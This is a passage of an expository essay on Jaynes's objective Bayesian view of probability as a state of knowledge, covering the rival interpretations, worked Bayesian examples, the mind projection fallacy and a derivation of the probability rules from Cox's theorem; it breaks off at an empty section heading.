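# Jaynes on probability as a state of knowledge, and what follows for objective Bayesian methods

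## What a probability might be about

Edwin Thompson Jaynes (1922–1998) was an American physicist who argued over some forty years that a probability describes what somebody knows about a thing and is not a property of the thing. He also held that two people who know the same things should assign the same probabilities, and he worked out methods for calculating them. Philosophers and statisticians call this kind of position objective Bayesianism, after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English mathematician who proved an early case of the theorem on learning from data that now carries his name. The word "objective" distinguishes it from subjective Bayesianism, whose defenders think that two people can reasonably assign different probabilities given the same information.

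The mathematics of probability does not determine what a probability is about. In 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reduced it to a few axioms: no probability is negative, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add up. Anyone who starts with some probabilities can use the axioms to calculate others. But the only starting values the axioms fix are 0 for the impossible and 1 for the certain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out. Lengths and areas, suitably scaled, also satisfy the axioms, though they are not probabilities.

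### One coin, four answers

Suppose a box holds ten coins, nine ordinary and one with heads on both sides. Someone takes out a coin without looking at it and gets ready to toss it. What is the probability that this coin lands heads?

A frequentist takes a probability to be a frequency, the share of trials in which an outcome occurs. The English logician John Venn, writing in 1876 about the proportion of male and female births, concluded that the probability simply is the proportion. Our coin has not been tossed yet, so there is no share to count, and after a single toss the share will be 0 or 1 whatever the coin is like. Later frequentists such as Richard von Mises therefore turned to the limit that the share would approach in an endless series of tosses. For this coin the limit is 1/2 or 1, depending on which coin it is. If we instead repeated the whole procedure, drawing a coin, tossing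 it and putting it back, the share of heads would approach 0.55, since nine draws in ten give heads half the time and the tenth always gives heads (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1). The next toss belongs to both series, and philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the reference class problem. It is worse for people, who belong to a great many classes, and von Mises accordingly thought that the "probability of death" of one particular person had no meaning at all.

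Other philosophers wanted a probability that could apply to a single toss. Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a certain "would-be", much as a man has a habit, and Karl Popper developed the idea in the 1950s and called it propensity. A chance in this sense exists whatever anyone knows. The most persuasive example is a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year whether or not a physicist is watching it. On this view, the coin in the person's hand has either a 1/2 chance of landing heads or a chance of 1, and the person doesn't know which. The chance is 0.55 only if one counts the blind draw from the box as part of the physical set-up.

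For the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a personal degree of belief that can be measured by betting. Your probability of heads is 0.55 if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 55 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. Somebody who distrusts the owner of the box might say 0.8. De Finetti would ask only that the person's probabilities fit together and change in the right way when new evidence arrives, and even wild opinions can meet those conditions.

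The economist John Maynard Keynes defended a fourth answer in his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*. He took a probability to be a relation between a statement and the evidence for it, something like logical implication but coming in degrees. Given only the description of the box, "this coin will land heads" has probability 0.55, whatever anyone would pay for the ticket. Different evidence would give a different number, and the two numbers would not conflict. The appeal of the idea is clearer in a criminal investigation, where there seems to be a fact about how strongly the evidence points to each suspect, whatever the detectives think. Frank Ramsey, a younger Cambridge philosopher, objected that he could not perceive these relations, and that the people who claimed to perceive them disagreed about what they were.

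Jaynes held a view similar to Keynes's. In his posthumous textbook *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (2003) described his theme as "probability theory as extended logic", meaning ordinary deduction where the information permits it and probability everywhere else. He made the dependence on evidence explicit by writing every probability as P(A|I), the probability of a statement A for a reasoner whose information is I. The following sections call I a state of knowledge.

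The figure of 0.55 in the box example assumes that each of the ten coins was equally likely to come out, which the description never stated. Much of the later argument is about how to fill this gap. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace built his definition of probability on the same assumption. He divided the number of cases that favour an event by the number of all possible cases, and required the cases to be ones "whose existence we are equally uncertain of". Critics have long asked what being equally uncertain could mean, other than assigning equal probabilities.

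### Learning from three tosses

All four camps can use the same arithmetic. Write P(A|BI) for the probability of A for someone who knows I and has also learned B. This is a conditional probability, and for Jaynes every probability is one. Two rules govern it. The sum rule, in its simplest form, is that a statement and its denial share the whole of the probability between them:

P(A|I) + P(not A|I) = 1

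The product rule gives the probability that two statements are both true:

P(AB|I) = P(A|I) × P(B|AI)

To get the probability of a dark sky and rain, take the probability of a dark sky and multiply it by the probability of rain given a dark sky. One can equally well begin with the rain. Bayes's theorem is what follows from that freedom. Let H be the statement that the drawn coin has two heads, and let D be some data about it. Writing the product rule in both orders gives P(D|I) × P(H|DI) = P(H|I) × P(D|HI), and dividing by P(D|I) gives the theorem:

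P(H|DI) = P(H|I) × P(D|HI) / P(D|I)

Suppose the coin lands heads on each of three tosses. The prior, P(H|I), is the probability of H before taking these tosses into account. One coin in ten has two heads, so the prior is 0.1. The likelihood, P(D|HI), is the probability of the data if H is true. It is 1, because a two-headed coin always lands heads. An ordinary coin gives three heads with probability 1/8. P(D|I) is the probability of three heads before one knows which coin it is. It equals 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2125. The posterior, P(H|DI), is therefore 0.1 / 0.2125, or about 0.47. Bayesians call the step from prior to posterior conditionalization.

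The probability of heads on a fourth toss is about 0.74. The coin has two heads with probability 0.47, in which case heads is certain, and otherwise heads has probability 1/2. Before the first toss, the probability of heads was 0.55. It rose because the tosses gave information about the coin, which itself did not change.

### The trouble with the prior

Suppose a stranger in a bar produces a coin and gets three heads in a row. The likelihoods are still 1 and 1/8, but there is no longer a box of coins to give a prior of 0.1. Someone who thinks that one such coin in a thousand has two heads ends up with a posterior of less than 1 percent, while someone who starts at 50 percent ends up at 89. After twenty heads in a row, both would be above 99.9 percent. But people often have to reach a conclusion from as little data as three tosses, and then the conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

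Leaving out the prior is also unattractive. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes describes a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out through a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewels. The policeman concludes that the man is a thief, but he can't deduce this, since the man might own the shop. He might have been walking home from a masquerade without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and gone in to protect his stock. Jaynes then supposes that every policeman sees such a scene several times a night and that the man always turns out to be innocent. Policemen would soon ignore such scenes. They would draw a different conclusion from the same evidence because their earlier experience was different.

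*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes 1968) gives a more technical example. Suppose we already know that a quantity cannot be greater than 6. A standard analysis that leaves this fact out might report a best estimate of 8, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 7 to 9. (The procedure that produces a 90 percent confidence interval would capture the true value in 90 percent of repetitions.) A Bayesian who assigns zero prior probability to values above 6 cannot make this mistake, because their posterior probability must also be zero. Few people would defend the estimate of 8. Jaynes thought that milder cases did more harm, where prior knowledge makes some values merely unlikely and the error is harder to notice.

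The prior matters, but the rules of probability do not supply it. By the 1960s, statisticians had two main responses. The majority, whom Jaynes called "orthodox", refused to use a prior unless it came from frequency data. A hypothesis such as "this drug works" has no frequency, so on their view it has no prior probability. The subjective Bayesians, whom Jaynes in 1968 called "personalistic", let each person use their own prior. Jaynes thought personal probability belonged to psychology, and he objected that it put the user's opinions into the analysis when science needed the facts those opinions rested on.

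Jaynes suspected that priors seem private and likelihoods public for a historical reason. Everybody accepts a theory of how to calculate the probability of three heads from a fair coin, but nobody had yet produced an accepted theory for calculating priors. He doubted the usual explanation, that likelihoods are frequencies and priors are not, because scientists almost never check their likelihoods by repeating the experiment and counting. His diagnosis is hopeful and may be wrong. If there is no such theory of priors to find, the subjective Bayesians are right to leave priors to personal judgment.

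### Jaynes and the people he argued with

Jaynes took his doctorate in physics at Princeton in 1950. He worked at Stanford until 1960 and then at Washington University in St Louis until he retired in 1992. He believed he was restoring the view of the Swiss mathematician James Bernoulli, in the early eighteenth century, and then Laplace, who he said had understood probability as an extension of logic to cases of incomplete information. By his account, their successors had abandoned this view. Keynes revived it in philosophy. In 1939 the English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys turned it into a working method for scientists, and Jaynes dedicated his book to him as the man who "saw the truth and preserved it". Jaynes took from the physicist R. T. Cox a 1946 argument that any consistent way of grading plausibility must follow the ordinary rules of probability. He also drew on the Hungarian mathematician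 George Pólya's detailed study of how people reason from incomplete evidence, and on entropy, the measure of uncertainty in Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication.

Jaynes's most important opponents were Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, who shaped twentieth-century statistics but disagreed with each other about much of it. Jaynes attacked methods such as significance tests, confidence intervals and unbiased estimators. Statisticians in this tradition judge a method by how it would perform over many repetitions. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) replied that a scientist wants to know how accurately the one data set at hand settles the question, and that good average performance does not guarantee a sensible answer in any particular case. He also attacks the "mind projection fallacy" in this paper, his name for mistaking one's own ignorance or imagination for a feature of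 nature.

Jaynes believed for some time that he agreed with the subjective Bayesian de Finetti, but later decided that they shared little more than a loose philosophical sympathy. He disagreed specifically about whether a state of knowledge determines a single prior with another subjective Bayesian, the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* appeared in 1954. He was surprised to find that he had almost no technical complaint against Kolmogorov, but he objected that Kolmogorov's axioms left out the principles for assigning probabilities in the first place, which he considered half of the subject.

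Jaynes wrote as a partisan, so his history is best read with caution. *Maxwell's daemon, the Turing machine, and Jaynes' robot* (2004), Toffoli's admiring review of the book, quotes a passage in which Jaynes describes Laplace's view as having come under "violent attack" from Venn, von Mises, Fisher, Neyman and others. He had been fairer in 1968, when he wrote that the orthodox had not originally rejected Bayesian methods out of dogma, and that their fundamental objection was the lack of any principle for making priors objective. He was trying to supply that principle himself, so he had to agree that it had been missing.

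Jaynes made most of the argument in five texts. *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, a pair of 1957 papers counted here as one text, introduced the rule of maximum entropy and used it to rederive part of physics. *Prior Probabilities* (1968) took up priors in general. *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) applied symmetry to a famous puzzle about choosing a chord of a circle at random. *Probability Theory as Logic* began as a 1989 workshop talk, which he published in 1990 and later revised. *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* grew out of lectures he first gave at Stanford in 1956, and he never finished it. His former student Larry Bretthorst edited the manuscript for publication in 2003 and left the missing chapters unwritten so that the work would remain Jaynes's own.

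Jaynes's position is a chain of four claims, and people disagree about different ones. The first is that a probability describes a state of knowledge. Venn and von Mises reject this because they think a probability is a frequency, and a believer in chances would say that it is true of some probabilities and false of others. The second is that degrees of plausibility ought to obey the sum and product rules. De Finetti and Savage accept this, for reasons based on bets and preferences, but they reject the third claim, that the same knowledge fixes the same probabilities for everyone. The fourth is that definite methods can find those probabilities. Jaynes uses maximum entropy where the information limits the possible answers without settling on one, and symmetry where there is hardly any information. Someone can accept the first three claims and still doubt the methods. The philosopher Timothy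 Williamson, for example, thinks that a hypothesis does have a probability on our present evidence, but he declines to give any procedure for measuring it. An objection to maximum entropy therefore doesn't undermine the claim that probability describes knowledge, but refuting that claim would remove the reason for wanting the methods.

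## Probability as a report of what someone knows

Jaynes's argument starts from the claim that a probability describes a state of knowledge. On this view, the 0.55 in the ten-coin example measures how strongly the description of the box supports heads. It isn't a property of the coin, as weight is, and it need not match the proportion of heads in any series of tosses.

Jaynes thought that most people who use probability had missed that it describes a state of knowledge. In the 1990 paper, he describes two forms of this mistake, which he called the mind projection fallacy. In form A, people take something they have imagined for a real property of nature. His oldest example is the gods that people invented to explain the weather. His modern example is the "stochastic" or random process, a phrase that makes randomness sound like a physical property of the process, like a stone's mass. In form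 B, people take their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature, concluding that an event has no cause because they know of none. He thought that physicists reasoned like this about quantum theory. He wrote that such arguments had vaguely troubled him for forty years before he saw, in late 1987, that they all contained the same error.

He supports the charge with a thought experiment about a computer program that calculates the time of each event from the times of the earlier ones by some complicated rule. The counts could still agree with the statistics of random events. An observer who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of discovering it by collecting more data, and might announce that no rule existed. Jaynes concludes that no statistical test can detect randomness, because a test can only show that the observer has failed to find a pattern. He is right that the observer's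 inference is bad, but a bad inference can have a true conclusion, and someone with other reasons to think that certain events lack causes does not commit the fallacy.

Many readers now meet the idea through Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. In *Probability is in the Mind*, on the site Read the Sequences, he writes that being ignorant of something is "a fact about my state of mind", not about the thing itself. This is Yudkowsky's summary of Jaynes's view, not a quotation from Jaynes. Jaynes made a similar point in a speech that Cook (2008) quotes in *Probability and information*, saying that probabilities "do not describe reality—only our information about reality". But Jaynes spoke of information rather than a state of mind. Unlike a state of mind, information can be written down and given to someone else, and Jaynes's later claims depend on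 this.

Yudkowsky also finds the fallacy well beyond probability, and Taliaferro (2018), in *Mind Projection*, lists it among the common fallacies of Western philosophy. Yudkowsky's *Mind Projection Fallacy* discusses old science fiction magazines whose covers showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if attractiveness were a property of the woman that any creature would notice. The error is clear in this example, since attraction depends on the observer. Jaynes and his opponents disagree about whether probability does too, so Jaynes needs separate arguments that the fallacy applies to it.

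### New information, same coin

Yudkowsky's main example is a coin that you know is biased, but you don't know toward which side or by how much. You toss it and cover it with your hand. Before you look, you have no more reason to expect heads than tails, so 0.5 seems the right probability for heads. Yet 0.5 is the one value that can't describe the coin's own tendency, because you know the coin is biased. The coin has also already landed, so when you lift your hand, your probability changes to 0 or 1 but the coin doesn't change.

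Suppose you learn that the coin lands on its favoured side 70 percent of the time, but you still don't know which side that is. Your probability of heads on the first toss is the average of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5. If the toss comes up heads, Bayes's theorem gives a probability of 0.7 that the coin favours heads. Your probability of heads on the second toss is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58.

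Even with an ordinary coin, the probability of heads depends on what the observer knows. František Bartoš and colleagues recorded about 350,000 hand tosses and found that coins land on the side that started face up slightly more often, about 51 percent of the time. Someone who saw the coin start heads up should therefore give heads a probability of 0.51, and someone who wasn't watching should give it 0.5. Yudkowsky imagines a robot that sees well and knows enough physics to watch a coin-flipping machine and predict the result with 90 percent accuracy. He says that there is no "real probability" in that case.

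He also uses a card puzzle. Somebody draws two cards at random from a set of four: the ace and two of spades and the ace and two of hearts. You ask whether they hold at least one ace, and they say yes. This rules out only the pair of twos, and one of the five remaining hands contains both aces, so the probability of two aces is 1/5. If you had asked whether they held the ace of spades, a yes would have left three hands and a probability of 1/3, and the same is true for the ace of hearts. The probabilities differ because the answers give you different information. A yes to the first question rules out one hand, while a yes to the second rules out three. The result looks paradoxical because anyone with at least one ace must hold one of those two, but the paradox comes from thinking of the probability as a property of the cards.

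### Inferring causes from effects

Jaynes points out that a conditional probability P(A|BI) need not describe a physical influence of B on A, since people constantly use such probabilities where B cannot cause A. For example, the sound of raindrops on a window makes clouds nearly certain, and dinosaur bones dug up in Wyoming make it nearly certain that dinosaurs once lived there.

Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two without putting the first one back. The probability that the first is red is 3/5. If the first was red, the probability that the second is red falls to 2/4, because the first draw physically removed a red ball. But if you learn only that the second ball was red, your probability that the first was red also falls to 2/4. The second draw can't have affected the first, but it gives you information about it, because the ball that came out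 second was not available to come out first.

Jaynes's more elaborate example concerns events that arrive at a steady average rate, such as telephone calls to an office. Let λ be the rate. The probability of a call in a very short time dt is λ dt, and for someone who knows λ, the calls in one period say nothing about the calls in another. The probability of getting through a whole period t without a call is the product of the probabilities of getting through each short stretch, which comes to e^(−λt). Adding up all the ways in which n calls could be spread over the period gives the Poisson distribution:

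P(n|λtI) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^n / n!

At a rate of one call per minute, we should expect four calls in the first four minutes. The probability of exactly eight is about 0.03.

Now suppose the office log shows that 20 calls came in the first ten minutes. How many came in the first four? Let n₁ be the number of calls in the first t₁ = 4 minutes and n₂ the number in the whole t₂ = 10 minutes. The product rule applies in either order:

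P(n₁|λI) × P(n₂|n₁λI) = P(n₂|λI) × P(n₁|n₂λI)

The Poisson formula supplies every term except the last. When we solve for that one, all the λs cancel:

P(n₁|n₂λI) = n₂! / (n₁! (n₂ − n₁)!) × (t₁/t₂)^n₁ × (1 − t₁/t₂)^(n₂ − n₁)

This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in n₂ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t₁/t₂. Each of the 20 calls is equally likely to have come at any time in the ten minutes, so it has a probability of 4/10 of falling in the first four. The expected number is 20 × 0.4 = 8, and the probability of exactly eight is now about 0.18.

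Jaynes points out that someone who knows the rate can ignore the number of earlier calls when predicting later ones, while someone who knows the total can ignore the rate when inferring the earlier calls, even though the rate is the only thing in the example that anyone might call a cause. The backward inference stays the same even if the total gives a sensible person reason to doubt the rate, as 20 calls in ten minutes would at one call per minute (the probability of 20 or more is about 0.003), because λ does not appear in the formula. Doubt about the rate matters a lot for prediction, however. After eight calls in four minutes, someone certain of the rate still expects six in the next six minutes, while someone who began with little idea of the rate would expect about twelve.

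The total also improves the estimate in the long run. A standard measure of accuracy is the mean square error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Without the total, the best estimate of n₁ is always 4, and its mean square error is also 4. With the total, the best estimate is 0.4 × n₂, and its mean square error for a given total is n₂ × 0.4 × 0.6, which averages 2.4 because n₂ averages 10. The total therefore multiplies the error by 1 − t₁/t₂, or 0.6, a result Jaynes based on what he called a "hand-waving argument". When the total is 20 calls, knowing it reduces the mean square error much more, from 20.8 to 4.8. But 4.8 is more than 4, so the person who has read the log is slightly less certain of the number than before, although their estimate is far better.

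The example shows that conditional probabilities do not always measure causal influence. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who defines probability as a tendency to produce results, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised it against propensity theories in 1985. It is less of a problem for frequentists, who can say that among all ten-minute periods with 20 calls, the average number in the first four minutes is eight. This is a claim about frequencies rather than anyone's knowledge.

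### An even chance and an even split

"The probability of heads is one half" can mean that the speaker has no reason to expect heads rather than tails, or that heads will come up about half the time in a long series of tosses. In *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (1994), a draft chapter of his textbook, Jaynes separates these claims and complains that almost all writers on probability had rejected the first in favour of the second. The second claim is much stronger, and it can turn out to be false.

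A coin that lands on one side 70 percent of the time shows how much a probability can differ from a frequency. If you don't know which side it favors, your probability of heads is 0.5 on the first toss, and still 0.5 on the thousandth if you haven't seen any of the results. Yet you are sure that the share of heads over a thousand tosses will be near 0.7 or 0.3, not 0.5. Your probability is the average of the frequencies you think possible, each weighted by how probable you think it is, and that average can be a value you know will not occur.

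People make mistakes when they confuse being undecided about one toss with being undecided about every sequence of tosses. For the coin with the hidden bias, HH and TT each have probability 0.29, while HT and TH each have 0.21. Laplace had already noticed that an unknown bias makes repeated results more likely than mixed ones. Someone who overlooks the possible bias might give all four sequences the same probability, which looks modest. If they do the same for all sequences of a thousand tosses, they become more than 99 percent certain that the share of heads will lie between 45 and 55 percent. To justify that prediction, they would have to know that the coin was fair, that the method of tossing favoured neither side, and that no toss influenced another. Jaynes calls this "the arrogance of the uninformed". The calculation is correct, and nothing in the theory shows that they have left something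 out.

The same confusion can mislead a scientist. Suppose a physicist measures the speed of light with an instrument that has a small unknown fault. If the errors of different measurements were independent, averaging a million of them would cut the error by a factor of a thousand. But the fault affects every measurement in the same way, so the average contains it too. The physicist's probabilities for the error in one measurement may be reasonable and still be of very little use for judging the error in the average.

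### Whose knowledge?

Jaynes's theory does not require the information behind a probability to be true, although the phrase "state of knowledge" suggests that it must be, since nobody can know something false. If the owner of the box lied and all ten coins have two heads, a person who believed the owner should still have said 0.55. In the draft chapter, Jaynes writes that the answer will be the correct conclusion from the information the reasoner received, even if it violently contradicts common sense. A probability is like the conclusion of a valid argument, which can be false if a premise is false. Williamson, who identifies a person's evidence with what they know, would say that the person only seemed to have that evidence.

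This leaves a gap in another of Jaynes's claims. He holds that a probability distribution, an assignment of probabilities to all the possibilities, is never factually right or wrong, and that some distributions predict better than others because they contain more relevant information. But the person the owner lied to has more information than someone who has heard nothing, and will make worse predictions. Information helps on average only if it is true, or at least usually true. So judging a distribution requires comparing it with the world at some point, even if the distribution describes only what someone has been told.

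For Jaynes, a probability describes what someone's information supports, which may differ from what they actually think. Suppose that a gambler sees the coin from the box land heads three times and feels about 20 percent sure that it has two heads. The probability on the gambler's information is 0.47. If probabilities described the gambler's state of mind, the answer would be 20 percent and the gambler would have made no mistake. To keep psychology out, Jaynes imagined a robot that reasons by fixed rules from whatever information people give it. In a passage reprinted in American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004), he accepts that probabilities are "subjective" in that they represent human information, but calls them "objective" because the information determines them, regardless of anyone's personality or hopes. Whether information does determine them for everyone is a separate question,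 and the third claim in Jaynes's chain is that it does.

So Yudkowsky's title is a little misleading as an account of Jaynes. The 0.47 is the probability that someone with that information ought to assign, even if everyone gets the arithmetic wrong and the number is in nobody's mind.

Replacing actual people with an ideal reasoner makes it hard to represent uncertainty about mathematical facts. Someone who hasn't looked up the thousandth digit of pi might reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10. But the definition of pi determines the digit, so a perfect reasoner with that definition would give the correct one a probability of 1. The person is uncertain because they haven't done the calculation, and a theory of what the information supports has no obvious way to represent this uncertainty.

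### Whether there are chances as well

Jaynes said that *all* probabilities describe information, and the examples with changing information do not prove this. Someone who guesses that a stone weighs three kilograms may revise the figure to four after weighing it, but this doesn't show that weight is in the mind. Similarly, the coin may have a real 0.7 chance of landing heads, and the person who moves from 0.5 to 0.58 may be getting closer to the truth about it. The examples do show that *some* probabilities describe information, since the 0.5 for the covered coin can't describe anything else. To get from "some" to "all", Jaynes needs a reason to think that real chances like the 0.7 don't exist.

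Jaynes turned to mechanics to answer the Swedish statistician Harald Cramér, who had written in 1946 that the probabilities of a die's faces are physical constants of that die. In the draft chapter, Jaynes replies with an experiment that he says anyone can do in the kitchen. He used the lid of a small pickle jar, which works well as a biased coin because its centre of gravity is far from its middle. He called the inside of the lid "heads", tossed it about six feet up and let it fall on a linoleum floor.

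How often the lid landed heads depended heavily on how Jaynes tossed it. A spinning object in free flight keeps its angular momentum pointing in a fixed direction, and a viewer looking from that direction always sees the same face of a tossed coin, however wildly the coin appears to tumble. A coin launched with heads up and its angular momentum pointing straight up therefore keeps heads uppermost until it hits the floor. Jaynes got 99 heads in 100 tosses of the lid this way, and none in 50 when he used the same method to get tails. He got no heads in 100 tosses when he made the lid spin on its edge like a top, and 54 in 100 when he tossed it end over end. He concluded that the lid has no physical probability of heads.

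Jaynes expected some readers to call these tosses cheating, and he challenged them to define a fair toss other than as one that produces the expected frequency. The challenge is a good one against Cramér's view, but it is less of a problem for Popper, who took a propensity to belong to the whole experimental arrangement and not to the coin alone. For Popper, each of the four ways of tossing the lid is a different arrangement with its own chance of heads, and the results look much as one would expect if he were right.

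Jaynes has another argument, which would also apply to Popper's arrangements. The result of a coin toss depends on how the coin left the hand, so once we understand the mechanism, the probability of heads becomes the probability of certain launches. The launches have causes too, in the thrower's muscles, and once we understand those, we have to ask about the probability of those causes. Jaynes compares chance to a child's ghost, which always retreats when someone looks closely, and concludes that it exists only in the imagination. But the argument works only if there is a mechanism to find at every step. If a process has none, as may be true of the decay of a radium atom, a chance remains. Jaynes expected physicists to find the missing causes within a century, but no argument about coins can support that prediction.

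Someone who believes in objective chances has a reply even if every event has a cause. A chance can depend on which set-up one specifies, just as a speed depends on what one measures it against, and speeds are still physical facts. Yudkowsky's machine gives heads half the time across all its runs, but, say, 90 percent of the time when it runs from the launch conditions that the robot has just seen. Both figures are facts about types of set-up. The robot and the human bystander consider different types, so they can both be right without either figure being about what they know.

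The draft chapter contains some of the best material for this reply. Jaynes asks us to picture all the possible ways to launch a coin and to mark each one H or T according to how the coin lands. If the coin turns fifty times in the air, a one percent change in its spin is enough to reverse the result, so the H and T regions form thin stripes. For an evenly balanced coin, neighbouring stripes are almost equally wide, so almost any smooth spread of launches will cover about as much H as T, and heads will come up about half the time. The stripes come from the laws of mechanics and the shape of the coin, and don't depend on anyone's opinion about coin tosses.

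Jaynes can answer that the stripes yield a half only when combined with a spread of launches, and a single toss has only one launch, which lies in one stripe. The spread must therefore describe either many tosses, which makes the half a frequency, or what somebody knows about this toss. So for a single toss, the number has to come from somebody's information. This seems right as far as it goes. The toss belongs to many types of set-up, and a person who wants a single probability should use the type that includes everything they know about the toss. Someone who believes in chances that depend on the set-up therefore has to consult their own information as well.

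Believers in physical chance can still insist that the chance is one of the things they have information about. Jaynes's treatment of the telephone calls seems to support them. When the rate is unknown he gives λ a prior, which raises the question of what he is uncertain about if there is no such thing as a chance per minute. For coins, he has an answer in a theorem of de Finetti's. Suppose that your probability for any sequence of tosses, however long, depends only on how many heads it contains and not on their order. Then your probabilities will be the same as those of someone who believes in a fixed but unknown chance of heads. What that person calls an unknown chance, you can call an unknown long-run frequency. You will both make the same predictions and the same bets, so no series of tosses can show which of you is right.

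## Why degrees of plausibility should follow the rules of probability

For frequencies, the sum and product rules are facts about counting. If it rained on 30 of the last 100 days, the other 70 were dry. If the wind blew on 12 of the 30 wet days, then 12 of the 100 days were both wet and windy, a fraction of 0.3 × 0.4. A probability that describes information isn't a count of anything, so Jaynes needed another reason for these rules. For example, counting doesn't show what mistake, if any, a juror makes by saying that the defendant is 70 percent likely to be guilty and 50 percent likely to be innocent.

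Jaynes's answer rests on Cox's theorem of 1946, which derives the rules from a few demands on any sensible way of grading plausibility.

### Instructions for a robot

Jaynes presented the theorem as a problem of designing an imaginary robot that reasons by rules we choose. A reader who dislikes those rules can design a different robot. Jaynes's robot handles only statements that are definitely true or false, even if nobody can find out which. It can reason about "Beethoven and Berlioz never met", but not about whether Beethoven's music has a better sustained quality than Berlioz's, though Jaynes was convinced that it does.

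Jaynes called his requirements desiderata because they express goals and do not assert that anything is true. Degrees of plausibility must be real numbers, and they must agree qualitatively with common sense. For example, if new information makes A more plausible but doesn't change how plausible B would be if A were true, then "A and B" must become more plausible and "not A" less so. Finally, the robot must be consistent, which for Jaynes meant that it gets the same result by every valid route, never ignores relevant evidence, and assigns the same plausibilities whenever it has the same knowledge. Subjective Bayesians reject this last demand, but Cox's theorem doesn't use it.

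### How "and" becomes multiplication

Write (A|I), without the P, for the plausibility of A given the information I, since nobody has yet shown that it is a probability. How should the robot work out (AB|I), the plausibility that A and B are both true? It can't do so from (A|I) and (B|I) alone. The next stranger you meet may well have a blue left eye, and may well have a brown right eye, but will hardly have both. The robot has to consider how plausible B would be if A were true:

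(AB|I) = F[(A|I), (B|AI)]

F is a function that we have yet to find. The engineer Myron Tribus tried all eleven ways of calculating (AB|I) from two or more of the plausibilities (A|I), (B|AI), (B|I) and (A|BI). All but two violated common sense in some extreme case. The two exceptions use either (A|I) and (B|AI), as here, or (B|I) and (A|BI).

Tribus's list covers only functions of those four numbers. The plausibility of "A and B" might also depend on what A and B are about. A designer who wants one rule for all subjects can exclude this dependence, but that is a further choice. *Not Bayes*, a chapter critical of Bayesian accounts of evidence, raises a general objection of this kind to Cox and Jaynes. It argues that their conditions need reasons, and that those reasons need further reasons in turn.

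Now add a third statement, C. The robot can combine A with B and then bring in C, or it can combine B with C and then bring in A. Write x for (A|I), y for (B|AI) and z for (C|ABI). Consistency requires both routes to give the same answer:

F[F(x, y), z] = F[x, F(y, z)]

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation. It excludes many rules that look reasonable, such as averaging. Suppose a robot plans a picnic and assigns a plausibility of 0.9 to dry weather, 0.6 to the train running if the weather is dry, and 0.3 to the café being open if both are true. If the robot averages the first two numbers, it gets 0.75, and averaging that with 0.3 gives 0.525. If it starts with the last two, it gets 0.45, and averaging that with 0.9 gives 0.675. The robot now has two plausibilities for the same picnic, based on the same information. Multiplication gives 0.162 either way.

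Cox solved the equation by assuming that F is smooth enough to differentiate. Differentiating both sides shows that the ratio of F's two slopes must have the form H(x)/H(y), where H is a function of one variable. Integrating 1/H gives a new scale on which F is addition, and taking the exponential of that gives a scale w on which F is multiplication:

w(AB|I) = w(A|I) × w(B|AI)

So the robot's rule for combining plausibilities must amount to multiplication on some scale, but the robot doesn't have to multiply them directly. For example, it could score a certainty as 0 and heads on a fair coin as −1, and add the scores, so that three heads in a row gets −3. On the scale w = 2^x, a score of −3 becomes 1/8, and adding scores becomes multiplying probabilities.

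Common sense limits the values w can take at the ends of the scale. If A is certain, "A and B" is exactly as plausible as B, so w must be 1 for a certainty. If A is impossible, "A and B" is impossible however plausible B is, so w must be 0 or infinite for an impossibility. Choosing infinity would only replace w with 1/w, so Jaynes chose 0.

### Negation and the sum rule

The robot also needs the plausibility of "not A". Jaynes assumed that it depends only on the plausibility of A, through some decreasing function S. Now there are again two routes to the same answer. The robot can find the plausibility of "A and B" by starting with A and then denying "not B", or by starting with B and then denying "not A". Requiring both to agree leaves only one family of functions:

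S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m)

Here m can be any positive number. The formula means that w(A|I)^m and w(not A|I)^m add to 1. If m is 2, for instance, heads and tails on a fair coin both get about 0.71, and two heads in a row get 0.5. Squaring these numbers gives 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Raising all the values to the same power preserves the product rule, so, as *Generalized probabilities in statistical theories* (2014) explains, we may as well call the m-th power the probability, which then obeys the ordinary product and sum rules. Jaynes compared this choice to the Kelvin scale of temperature, which physicists prefer because it gives their laws the simplest form.

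The juror who said 70 and 50 percent may therefore have made no mistake. On a scale with m of about 1.37, those figures correspond to probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39. But on that scale, the juror must also give about 60 percent each to heads and tails on a fair coin. If the juror gives 50 percent to each, no single scale makes all the numbers consistent.

The robot can now handle every logical combination of statements, because "and" and "not" are enough to build them all. For example, the probability of "A or B" is P(A|I) + P(B|I) − P(AB|I). Four statements can be true or false in 16 ways, and the probabilities of those 16 cases determine the probabilities of all 65,536 statements that one can build from the four.

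The rules also explain why some evidence is more convincing than other evidence. Suppose that rain by ten o'clock is always preceded by clouds. By Bayes's theorem, seeing clouds then divides the probability of rain by the prior probability of clouds. If the prior probability of rain is 0.2 and that of clouds is 0.5, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.4. If the prior probability of clouds is only 0.25, it rises to 0.8. Jaynes's policeman is so sure about the masked man because men rarely climb out of broken windows with bags of jewels.

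Jaynes showed that any rules that use real numbers and differ in content from the rules of probability must break one of his desiderata. He did not show that the rules of probability are consistent, and, citing Gödel's theorem, he thought it an open question whether anyone could. For finite problems there seems little to worry about, since the proportions of balls in an urn obey both the sum and product rules.

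### The weakest link

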